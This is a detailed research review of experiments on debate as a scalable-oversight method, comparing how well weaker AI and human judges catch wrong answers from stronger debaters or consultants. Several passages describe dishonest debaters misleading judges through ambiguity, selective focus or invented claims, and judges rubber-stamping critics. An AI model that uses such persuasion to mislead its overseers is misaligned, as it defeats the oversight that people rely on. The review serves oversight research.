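When the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, three of the four judges were more accurate with debate than when answering directly, with Gemma 7B again the exception. Khan and colleagues had already found that AI judges in this setting scored 76% with debate and 48% alone, and the new study extended the result to other texts and models. Stronger judges also tended to be more accurate under every protocol.

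Gemma 7B's failure is more informative on these tasks than on the others, where the judge had already seen everything and a debate may have had little to add. Here the article was hidden, so the debaters could give the judge new information by quoting passages. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the article word for word. Yet Gemma 7B, like every other judge, did best when the researchers gave it the article. The science-fiction stories run to about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), several times the length of a debate. So the smallest judge got more out of a long text than out of two short arguments about it, which suggests that it had more trouble weighing the arguments than reading.

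### When the stronger model picks the wrong answer

Anyone using debate to train a model would want to know whether the judge notices when that model is wrong. Kenton and colleagues examined this with open consultancy and its debate counterpart, open debate. For open debate, they reused their existing debates and labelled one debater in each the protagonist, the one defending the answer Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly. The relabelling changes no verdicts, because the arguments are the same, but it lets them measure how often the judge follows the model when the model is right and when it is wrong.

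In open consultancy, the judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it had chosen the right or the wrong answer, so their accuracy was high when it was right and low when it was wrong. In open debate, they were slightly less accurate than in open consultancy when the protagonist was right, and much more accurate when it was wrong. Judges also rejected wrong answers less often in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy. The researchers suspect this is because the questions Gemini Pro 1.5 gets wrong are harder than average, while in assigned consultancy the consultant also defends wrong answers to easy questions.

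Better detection of wrong answers added little to overall accuracy because there were few wrong answers to detect. On the tasks with nothing hidden, Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the correct answer on 84% of questions. For each percentage point of accuracy that debate loses on those questions, it has to gain more than 5 points on the other 16% to break even. On the tasks with a hidden article, where the model was right on 88% of questions, debate has to gain more than 7 points. Overall, open consultancy was more accurate than debate on the tasks with a hidden article. On the tasks with nothing hidden, the strongest judge was about equally accurate under both protocols, while the weaker judges were less accurate with debate.

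On the tasks with nothing hidden, debate's gain over open consultancy rises from negative to about zero as the judge gets stronger, so debate and judge strength look like complements. The same verdicts showed the largest gain for judges of middling strength when the baseline was direct answering. Weak judges probably do worse with debate than with open consultancy because they can no longer defer to a consultant that is right 84% of the time.

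Equal accuracy can also hide a difference that matters in training. In an invented example, 84 of 100 answers are right and 16 are wrong. Under open consultancy, a judge approves 80% of both the right and the wrong answers. Under debate, it approves 75% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones.

| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 67.2 | 63 |
| Wrong answers approved | 12.8 | 8.8 |
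| Judge's accuracy | 70.4% | 70.2% |

Both judges are right about 70% of the time, but the one with a debate rewards about a third fewer wrong answers and withholds reward from about four more right ones. Kenton and colleagues think noticing the stronger model's mistakes is perhaps the most important thing for training. If so, debate did better in their experiment than its accuracy suggests. Their study involved no training, but the same group took that up in 2026.

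### Why the weakest and strongest judges did worse

Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the protocols, that Gemini Pro 1.5 had no weakness that debate could make up for, and that none of the judges had been prepared to judge debates. Some evidence supports each explanation, but the first two better explain why debate would make no difference than why it would make judges do worse.

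Gemma 7B scored lower with the debates than it did alone, so the transcripts must have affected its answers, and for the worse on balance. Long inputs may have been part of the cause. When the researchers put six worked examples before the question, Gemma 7B failed to give an answer on debates in three of the tasks, and some of its replies made no sense, though invalid answers were rare in the main experiment. Judges in general also tended to favour an answer because of its position, first or second, and did so more in debates than under the other protocols. Even a partial bias of this kind lowers accuracy, because the researchers put the correct answer first half the time, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score 50%.

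Gemini Pro 1.5 may have done worse with debate because it was as strong as the debaters, or because it was already good at the questions. A debate gives the judge a polished case for the wrong answer on every question, including those the judge would have got right alone. Suppose that debates turn 8% of a judge's right answers into wrong ones and 30% of its wrong answers into right ones. A judge that scores 60% alone would lose 4.8 points and gain 12, while one that scores 84% alone would lose 6.7 points and gain 4.8. At these rates, debate stops helping once a judge scores about 79% alone, whoever the debaters are. An experiment with no debater stronger than the judge can't show which explanation is correct.

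The judge was at a slight disadvantage to the debaters. The debaters could reason in private before writing, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues count among the ways the study created a capability gap, and they could choose among four drafts, while the judge had to answer immediately. So the judge had something to learn from the debates, but it did worse with them than without them.

Some of Gemini Pro 1.5's mistakes also had little to do with its strength as a judge. Besides the logic puzzles, the researchers read 12 debates about common misconceptions that it had judged wrongly. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had read it in a way that suited its answer. In two, the honest debater argued badly. In two more, the dishonest debater steered an inattentive judge towards only part of the question. In one, the judge made a logical error, and in the last, the answer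 depended on a fact that nobody could settle without an outside source. A stronger judge would have avoided the logical error and perhaps the inattention, but not most of the other mistakes.

The third explanation is that fine-tuning prepares models to answer questions, because users ask questions and benchmarks test the answers, while judging a debate is unfamiliar. Kenton and colleagues tried two simple remedies. Giving the judge six worked examples brought no significant improvement. Letting it reason in writing before its verdict either made no difference or reduced its accuracy, perhaps because a weak judge then relied on its own reasoning instead of the debaters' better arguments.

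Training the judges did help in one later experiment. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* describes fine-tuning two weak judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, on debates between stronger GPT-4o debaters about hard multiple-choice questions. The judges gained about 6 percentage points over a strict baseline, the same models fine-tuned on the same questions without the debates. Without fine-tuning, debate brought no improvement over direct answering. The experiment also used harder questions than most earlier work, so fine-tuning may not be the only reason debate helped.

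It also bears on the second explanation, because each model judged debates between copies of itself. GPT-3.5 gained from GPT-4o's debates but not from these, as one would expect if a judge needs debaters stronger than itself. But GPT-4o mini seemed to gain even from debates between copies of itself, and the result for GPT-4o was not significant.

Finding questions that leave strong models room to improve has since become a problem. *When does debate help a weak judge?* lists several datasets its researchers dropped because their models already scored about as high as the answer key's accuracy allowed.

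### Stronger debaters, and a replication on math problems

Kenton and colleagues also kept the judge fixed and varied the debaters. They ran one-round debates between the four models and a version of Gemini Pro 1.5 that chose the best of four drafts. They then rated each of the five debaters by how often it persuaded the judge, using the Elo system from chess. On the paper's scale, a debater rated 100 points above its opponent is expected to win about 61% of their debates.

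More persuasive debaters led to somewhat higher accuracy, mainly on the tasks with a hidden article. On tasks without one, the debaters' ratings differed less and accuracy hardly changed. Choosing the best of four drafts raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating but did not significantly raise the judge's accuracy. Every debater was more persuasive when it argued for the correct answer, but that advantage did not clearly grow with skill, as it had for Khan and colleagues. The researchers call the effect on accuracy weakly positive evidence for debate.

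A judge's model family did affect its ratings. Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest, and Gemini Pro 1.0 rated those of Gemma 7B, another Google model, relatively highly. In the main experiment this preference could not favour either side, because both debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5. Still, two judges of equal accuracy may respond differently to the same argument.

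A month later, Panickssery, Sudhir and Kaunismaa (2024), in *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*, repeated part of the study with different models. They made 100 two-answer questions from grade-school math problems, wrote a false proof for each wrong answer, and paired seven debaters against one another in single-round debates. The four judges were Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, both open models from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Having a weaker and a stronger judge from each company would have been a good way to separate the effect of strength from that of model family, but the gains from debate were too small to compare.

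Debate did not consistently beat direct answering for these judges and was only slightly better than assigned consultancy. With 100 questions, and assuming debate changes the judge's answer on a fifth of them, a gain would have to be about 9 percentage points to stand out from chance. The result confirms that debate brought no large benefit on such problems, but any of the four judges could have had a small gain or a small loss, so it shows little about how the benefit depends on the judge.

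More persuasive debaters did not lead to higher accuracy in the replication either. One reason may be that persuading these judges had little to do with being good at math. Both Llama judges rated GPT-4o the least persuasive of the seven debaters. As a judge, GPT-4o ranked itself fifth and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo first. Judges again tended to favor themselves or related models. Llama 2 7B rated the larger Llama 2 13B the most persuasive, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rated itself first.

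Results have remained disappointing with newer models. Elasky and Nakasako tested GPT-5-mini as debater with GPT-5-nano as judge, and Alibaba's open models Qwen3-8B as debater with Qwen3-4B as judge. Debate did not meaningfully improve either judge's accuracy over a matched form of consultancy on coding problems or the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI.

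## Does the judge's strength matter differently when it cannot see the evidence?

In Kenton and colleagues' study, debate helped most reliably when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Earlier researchers had developed that design on a dataset called QuALITY. Most of its questions are about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words, obscure enough that judges almost never know them. The answers are in the text, but finding them takes careful reading. In the hard part of the dataset, most readers who had 45 seconds with the story chose a wrong answer, while readers with unlimited time were right 89% of the time.

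Each question has four possible answers. For a debate, the experimenters keep the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and assign a debater to each. The debaters read the whole story and quote from it.

### Judges with a few minutes to search the story

The earliest of these experiments limited the judge's time with the story but did not hide it. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, with one to three short quotes. The two writers on a question worked independently, so neither rebutted the other. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question with the full story on screen, shown alone, with the writers' quotes, or with both the quotes and the arguments. Accuracy varied slightly depending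 on which earlier readers had found the wrong answer tempting.

| What the judge saw | Wrong answer tempted hurried and careful readers | Hurried readers only | Careful readers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Story and quotes | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Story, quotes and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

The quotes raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and adding the arguments then lowered it by 2 to 5. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they distrusted and ignored the arguments. Workers who did well with the story alone also tended to do well with the arguments (correlation 0.43), so the arguments did not make the poor searchers as accurate as the good ones.

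One possible explanation was the lack of rebuttal. Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, paid ten writers to produce counter-arguments. They also used better judges, the top 16 of 32 in a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. These judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the story and quotes, and 72.2% with the arguments and counter-arguments as well, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result was much the same when the researchers changed the pay so that judges earned more on average by abstaining when they were less than 75% sure. The arguments were not badly written, since members of the team rated them above 7 out of 10 on average.

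Picking better judges and giving them more time therefore did not turn the small loss into a gain. But these judges could look for the answer in the story themselves. Reading the arguments used up some of the few minutes they had for the story, and the arguments contained little that they couldn't find with a quick search guided by the quotes.

### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story at all, and they recruited stronger debaters. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Judges could question the debaters after each round and chose when to stop, with a small score penalty for each extra round. The team also ran debates and assigned consultancies with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters. People judged all 413 sessions.

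| Who argued | Debate | Assigned consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 debates) | 74% (96 consultancies) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 debates) | 80% (76 consultancies) |

The 10-point difference with human debaters was significant (p = 0.04), but the 2-point difference with GPT-4 was not. The team did not measure how accurately judges answered without help. Judges nearly always started close to 50/50, though, so debate between people added about 34 points. The team estimated that the highest possible accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

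Oddly, judges who never saw the story scored higher than those who had five minutes with it. The comparison is rough because the questions and the people differed, and the judges in the two-turn study, who had the five minutes, could abstain. Leaving out abstentions raises their score with arguments to about 78%, still below the 84% scored by judges who never saw the story.

A question from Parrish and colleagues illustrates what a judge loses without the story. It asks about the main concern of an alien ship that is carrying off some people. The right answer is that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The writers arguing for the two answers both quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased by damaged passengers. One took this as a sign of bounty hunters, who typically want their captives in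 good condition. The other pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. Anyone with the story can check that with a text search, but a judge without it, however intelligent, has to reason from the fact that the first writer produced no quote about bounty hunters.

People differ in how well they do that reasoning. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the best two judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and everyone in the better half of the judges scored at least 90%. If the other half judged as many debates, their average was at most 78%. Some of this spread is luck, since a judge who is right 84% of the time has about a 4% chance of getting 18 debates in a row right, and the best two judges were identified only after the results were known. But all the judges knew equally little about the stories at the start, so apart from luck, the better judges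 must have gained more by using the debates better.

The results with GPT-4 as debater suggest that a judge's skill helps only when the debaters supply enough evidence. GPT-4's debates supplied about 127 characters of new quotation per round, against 362 in debates between people. In debates, 35% of the material GPT-4 quoted had already appeared, compared with 3% for people. With so little new evidence, debate did no better than consultancy, although the judges came from the same group.

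### AI judges beside human judges

In early 2024, Khan and colleagues tested whether AI systems could do both jobs, in the first large comparison of AI and human judges on these stories. Their best debater was GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words in total. They recruited 30 human judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with the others and explained their verdicts well. After five weeks of trial runs, they collected 953 judgments on 47 questions in the final test.

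| | AI judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 48% | 60% |
| Assigned consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Debate minus unaided | 28 points | 28 points |
| Debate minus consultancy | 22 points | 10 points |

The people scored higher than the AI judges in every row, so by these figures they are the stronger group. Debate's gain over answering unaided was 28 points for both groups, but on the other scales it was larger for the people. Debate removed 70% of the people's errors and 54% of the AI judges', and the gain in log-odds was 1.59 for the people and 1.23 for the AI judges. Debate's gain over consultancy was smaller for the people, at 10 points compared with 22, or 0.73 compared with 0.99 in log-odds. As a share of errors removed, it was about the same for both groups (45% for the people and 48% for the AI judges).

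The unaided score for people is the least reliable number in the table. It comes from 24 questions that were separate from the 47 on which they judged debates. They made 480 judgments on those 24 questions, but people who haven't read a story tend to share the same hunches about it, so 24 is closer to the real sample size. The score could easily be off by 10 points. If people would have scored 50% unaided on the 47 test questions, as Michael and colleagues' judges presumably would have, their gain from debate was 38 points, clearly larger than the AI judges' gain. These data support, at most, the claim that the gain holds or widens.

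It is more certain that debate's advantage over consultancy is smaller with human judges, and the middle row shows why. The AI judges scored only 54% under consultancy, not much better than the 50% that a judge would score by believing every consultant. The people resisted wrong consultants better, though far from perfectly, so debate had less to add. Debate therefore seems to substitute for whatever made the people harder to fool.

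It is less clear that these people were better at the task itself. An AI judge given the full story answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. The researchers did not run that test with people, but they cite the 89% that careful human readers scored on the hard part of QuALITY. They expect people to do at least that well on the questions in their study, because they kept only those that every careful reader had answered correctly. So an AI judge that could read about as well as the people was 12 points worse at judging debates. Accuracy with the full text did not predict accuracy with only the quotes, at least between these two groups. The people had also been selected and had practiced for weeks, while the AI judges had not.

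### Weaker and stronger AI judges

Khan and colleagues also showed identical transcripts on 400 questions to several AI judges, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Every judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Accuracy rose clearly with the judge's general ability under debate but barely moved under consultancy, so debate's lead widened. The lead narrowed when the judges were people instead of AI models. Stronger AI judges of that generation were better at comparing two cases but about as easily misled when they heard only one, whereas people were better at both.

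The paper reports these results for individual judges only in charts, and summarises them with a measure called performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (accuracy under the protocol − accuracy unaided) / (accuracy with the full story − accuracy unaided)

This is Hake's ratio with a more realistic ceiling, the judge's own score when it can read the full story. Debate recovered about 60% of the gap, and its advantage over the other protocols grew with the judge's ability. Consultancy recovered a smaller share for stronger judges, which can happen even if they score just as well with a consultant as weaker judges do. If two judges both score 48% unaided and 54% with a consultant, the one that scores 80% with the full story recovers 19% of its gap, while the one that scores 92.5% recovers 13% because its gap is larger.

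By the same measure, people recovered 86% of the gap if the ceiling is Michael and colleagues' 92.5%, or 97% if it is the 89% scored by QuALITY's own readers.

The widening gap between the AI judges is hard to attribute to strength alone, because GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest judge, was also the debater and the model that picked the most persuasive drafts. Its debaters were in effect optimised to persuade it. When GPT-4-Base picked the drafts instead, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge was lower and rose less as the debaters became more skilled. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1 always judged arguments that another model had picked, so part of GPT-4-Turbo's lead may come from judging arguments it had picked itself.

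Other differences between the judges are harder to explain that way. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell significantly when debates went beyond two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo kept its accuracy in longer debates. Worked examples of judged debates raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about 6 points but did not improve GPT-3.5-Turbo's. GPT-3.5-Turbo was also the most likely to change its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. A weak judge seems to lose track of the argument, especially in longer debates.

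The human judges' accuracy varied less from person to person under debate than under consultancy. This is weak evidence that debate helps weaker judges most. Each person judged only about 23 debates and 23 consultancies, and chance alone spreads scores more around consultancy's 78% than around debate's 88%, so the pattern would be likely even if all 21 people were equally good.

### More persuasive debaters

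Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters of varying skill from four base models by changing the number of drafts and rounds of criticism. They rated each debater by how often it persuaded the judge in a tournament on 291 questions, without using the correct answers. Each debater then debated a copy of itself on 400 other questions, and the researchers compared its rating with the judge's accuracy.

GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were all more accurate judges when the debaters were more persuasive, and the more capable judges were more accurate at every level of debater skill. Accuracy rose because the more persuasive debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. Under consultancy, accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive. The researchers suggest that models trained on human feedback are already good at defending right answers and poor at defending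 wrong ones, so picking the best of many drafts helps most when the answer is wrong, but in a debate the opponent defending the right answer also improves.

Michael and colleagues had found roughly the same pattern. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised judges' accuracy under debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it under consultancy from 80% to 74%. Human consultants deceived the judge in 40% of the sessions in which they argued for the wrong answer, compared with only 13% for GPT-4. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 lied than when it told the truth, perhaps because they caught its clumsy lies.

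In a separate test by Khan and colleagues, with 519 judgments on 32 questions, human judges were also less accurate when the AI debaters were weaker. AI judges rated Claude 2.1 far higher than GPT-3.5, but the two produced very similar results with human judges. People and AI judges therefore do not find the same things persuasive, which is a reason to be careful with the ratings.

The trend for debate has held up better than the one for consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also found that judges became more accurate as debaters grew stronger, but in its one-turn experiments their accuracy rose with the consultant's skill too. Kenton and colleagues' later test, described in the previous section, found only a weak trend for debate.

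Most of these results suggest that, for a fixed judge, debate's lead over consultancy grows with the skill of the systems it oversees, at least when the judge can't see the text.

### Facts or arguments?

Khan and colleagues tested how quotes and arguments each affected the judge's accuracy by letting debaters use only verified quotes, only arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo as judge was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone, in both debate and consultancy. Parrish and colleagues' judges had also done best with quotes and no arguments. In both studies, free text seems to have helped the side with the wrong answer, because debaters can write anything but can quote only what is in the story.

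So on these tasks debate works mainly by giving the judge facts. Suppose, as a simple model, that the debate brings out the decisive passage on a share *q* of questions, and the judge recognises its importance on a share *k* of those. On all other questions the judge guesses and is right half the time. Accuracy is then ½ + *qk*/2, a gain of *qk*/2 over guessing.

| | Weak judge (*k* = 0.5) | Strong judge (*k* = 0.9) |
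|---|---|---|
| Poor debaters (*q* = 0.4) | 10 points | 18 points |
| Good debaters (*q* = 0.8) | 20 points | 36 points |

Judge strength and debater quality multiply, so better debaters help a strong judge more than a weak one. The two are also complements in log-odds. If *q* is zero, even a very strong judge gains nothing. Unlike in the earlier toy model of a judge and a critic, the gain never shrinks as the judge improves, because without the story the judge's unaided score stays at 50%.

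Human judges' mistakes suggest that a shortage of good quotes limited their accuracy more than their ability to weigh those quotes did. In Khan and colleagues' debates, human judges chose the wrong answer 12% of the time. In two thirds of those cases the debater with the right answer had picked its quotes badly, and in a quarter the judge had misread something or missed key evidence (one mistake could have several causes). Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of the mistakes in their human debates to poor use of evidence by the honest debater, and 38% to an inattentive judge. For the AI judges, whose accuracy was 12 points lower, the ability to weigh quotes must have mattered a good deal as well.

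Consultancy demands more of the judge than debate does, because the judge has to get the decisive passage from a consultant who may be hiding it. Judges failed to do so in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, and in 74% in Khan and colleagues'. In debates, letting human judges question the AI debaters did not change the judges' accuracy, and letting an AI judge do so lowered its accuracy, although a strong judge might be expected to benefit most from asking questions.

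In these experiments, intelligence can't replace evidence the judge has never seen. The same applies wherever an AI system has read far more than its overseer can, such as the results of ten thousand lab runs or the full history of a large piece of software. A smarter overseer would still need someone to point out the relevant part. The size of the gain may not carry over, for two reasons.

Two features of these experiments may have made the judge's task easier. First, debaters could use verified quotes. Khan and colleagues expect that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out. Some of what a strong AI system knows isn't written in any text it could quote. Second, the judges had no opinions about the questions. Michael and colleagues note that they did not test judges with strong prior views,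 which people are less likely to have about a science-fiction story than about, say, nutrition.

### When the judge can read the text

Debate's advantage when the judge can't see the story is easy to overrate, because it comes partly from the experimenter's choice to hide the story. An AI judge that had the whole 5,000-word story scored 92.5%, against 76% for one that had to rely on a debate, so there would be no reason to hold a debate if the judge could read the story. The experiment stands in for real tasks where reading everything is impossible or too expensive, and there will be fewer of these as AI judges become able to read more.

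Khan and colleagues hid the story from the judge after debate had failed in tests where nobody had private information. They first had GPT-4 debate itself and judge the debates on ten standard benchmarks. Debate did worse than ordinary prompting on all of them except TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong, the debaters didn't know enough to make a persuasive case. GPT-4's debates didn't help a weaker judge, Claude 2, on general-knowledge questions either. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments and recommended trying again with the next generation of models.

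The later experiments in the previous section mostly show the same split. Even the fine-tuned judges gained only about 6 points on questions with nothing hidden, while Khan and colleagues' judges gained 28 points without any training.

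## How much better than the judge must the critic be?

Some judges have gained more than that without any training, on tasks where they could see everything the debaters saw. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested proposer-critic debate with five pairs of models. Three of the judges labelled answers much more accurately with a critic than under open consultancy, and the other two gained almost nothing. The researchers think that for a judge to gain much, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

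### Five pairs of models

The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A program was correct if it passed tests that the models could not see. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

In every pair, the debater and the judge came from the same model family, and the debater was the better solver. The critic was a second copy of the debater. After the critic declared whether it agreed with the proposed answer, both copies wrote two rounds of speeches. Scores are macro-F1 out of 100.

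| Debater / judge | Task | Judge's solve rate alone | Gain from debate over open consultancy | Did the critic label answers better than the judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | Yes (85.6 against 66.1) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5% | +14.0 | Yes (89.8 against 71.9) |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 28.8% | +15.7 | Yes (74.1 against 62.1) |
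| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | +1.4 | No (73.1 against 78.9) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | −0.2 | Hardly (73.5 against 72.9) |

The last column treats the critic's "agree" or "disagree" as a verdict and compares it with the judge's verdict when the judge saw the answer but no speeches. The critics' scores are calculated from the paper's counts of their errors.

A judge's solve rate does not predict whether it gained. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of its puzzles and gained 14 points, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its coding problems and gained almost nothing. But the puzzles are much harder, so solving 12.5% of them may take a stronger model than solving 59% of the coding problems. Among the three coding judges, the best solver was the one that gained. On code, the difference in solve rate between debater and judge is no better at predicting gains. It was 8.5 points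 in the pair that gained, and 8.7 and 13.2 points in the two that did not.

Judges gained mostly by approving fewer wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly approved an answer on 18.3% of the puzzles under consultancy and on 8.3% with debate, and it rejected almost no right answers under either protocol. Wrong approvals do more harm in training than wrong rejections. But the puzzle results are based on few verdicts. Each of the two puzzle judges made 13 fewer mistakes with debate, and the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's gain runs from 6 to 23 points. The two coding pairs without a measured gain could also have a small one, of up to about 3 to 5 points.

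One of the researchers behind earlier debate experiments, commenting on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the team's forum post about the study, worried that macro-F1 favours debate. Consultancy makes judges approve more answers, and macro-F1 penalises lopsided verdicts even when the judge is only guessing. The team calculated that, on the coding problems, a judge guessing at random with Qwen3.5-35B's approval rates would score 49.8 with debate and 48.7 under consultancy, so this effect accounts for about 1 of the 14 points. Measured by accuracy, the three gains were 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points.

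### One critique does nearly all the work

In a shorter version of debate, the judge saw the answer and the critic's opening assessment but no further speeches. This worked about as well as the full debate for the three judges that gained. Scores with one critique and with a full debate were 84.6 and 83.3 for Qwen3.5-35B, 89.6 and 90.6 for Gemini 3 Flash, and 76.1 and 77.3 for Opus 4.5. The two versions led to the same verdict on 94% to 99% of questions. For the Gemini models, one critique cost an estimated 13 cents per puzzle, against 49 cents for a full debate.

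The extra speeches led the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, to approve 104 answers it would otherwise have rejected and to reject 28 it would have approved, but its macro-F1 did not improve. Elasky and colleagues limit the conclusion to judging at test time, since rebuttals might still be useful in training.

A critic adds computation as well as criticism, so the team checked whether more computation alone would help. They gave the judge two independent consultants, each defending its own answer. For Qwen3.5-35B, the score rose from 69.5 to 71.7, which could be due to chance. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 69.4 to 63.8. More one-sided argument therefore does not replace a critic. But the judge might do as well by using the extra computation to check the answer a second time itself.

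### How the gain follows the critic's lead

Models are often better at checking answers than at producing them, but Elasky and colleagues found that this doesn't fully explain the gains. All the debaters, including those in the two pairs that failed, were better at checking: they solved 60% to 74% of the problems but graded 76% to 91% of the answers correctly. In the two failed pairs, the judge could already grade answers about as well as the critic, so the critic could add little.

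Two further tests varied the critic's lead over the judge on the same debates. In one, a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, read the transcripts that Qwen3.5-35B had judged. In the other, both judges used a simpler prompt. The original prompt told them to treat the proposer's defence as biased, trace an example themselves and reject a program only if they could name an input on which it fails. Qwen3.5-35B judged one-sided material better with the simpler prompt, partly because the original instructions seem to have encouraged it to invent bugs in correct programs.

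The table sets the critic's lead beside the gain from a single critique. Both are measured against the judge who sees the answer alone.

| Critic | Judge | Critic's lead | Gain from one critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 17.9 | 17.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B, simpler prompt | 11.0 | 10.1 |
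| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-122B, simpler prompt | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-122B | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | −5.8 | −1.6 |

There is no sign that a critic needs a minimum lead over the judge to help. A critic that was 5 points better than the judge added about 5 points, and one that was 18 points better added about 18. Part of this is arithmetic, because a judge who copies the critic gets the critic's score. This matches the toy model from earlier with an uptake close to 1. The empirical finding is that these judges either copied their critics or did something with the same result.

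On these transcripts, debate helped less when the judge was stronger. Under the original prompt, the stronger judge raised the score for consultancy from 69.2 to 80.5 but the score for debate only from 83.3 to 83.7, so debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, the gain fell from 46% to 16%. With the simpler prompt it fell from 7.3 points to 1.9, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. The critic seems to set the limit, since it scored 85.6 on these answers and neither judge scored above 84.7 with its help under either prompt.

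But the stronger judge was the same model as the debaters, which limits what we can conclude from the result about oversight. Ability also explains only part of the critic's lead, since Qwen3.5-122B scored 85.6 as a critic but 80.1 as a judge of the same answers. The researchers suspect the prompts, because they had told the judge to be far more sceptical than the critic. Better instructions for the judge might close some of the gap with less compute than a critic would need. The instructions would have to suit the model, since gpt-oss-20B did worse with the simpler prompt on every protocol, partly because it more often failed to give its verdict in the required format.

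### Checking or copying?

To find out how judges reached their verdicts, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' written reasoning. Claude noted whether the judge had done its own work, such as tracing the program or constructing a counterexample, or had restated what someone else said. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done its own work.

| Judge | Answer alone | Open consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
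|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The judges that gained nearly always checked answers, whatever the protocol. The two that did not gain checked most answers when they had no critic, but gpt-oss-20B checked only 16% to 31% when it had one. Elasky and colleagues conclude that these two judges treated the critic as a witness whose testimony they had to summarise.

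Judges can do visible work without being independent, though. On the puzzles, 89% to 100% of wrong approvals came from judges that accepted the proposer's rule and then checked the answer against it. The June 2026 version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* is more sceptical about the judges than the paper is. It reports their recall, the share of cases of a given kind that a judge identifies correctly. For Qwen3.5-35B, recall fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it was wrong, and for gpt-oss-20B it fell from 0.903 to 0.564. The team infers that judges are probably rubber-stamping the critic much of the time.

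So the judge that supposedly verified was no better at catching a mistaken critic than the one that supposedly summarised. The comparison is unfair to Qwen3.5-35B, because its better critic made mistakes mainly on harder questions. Even so, I see little sign in these numbers of the protection against bad critics that real checking should bring.

### What the transcripts show

The paper prints three debates in full, two as examples of success and one of failure. In all three, the critic helped less than the paper's explanation suggests.

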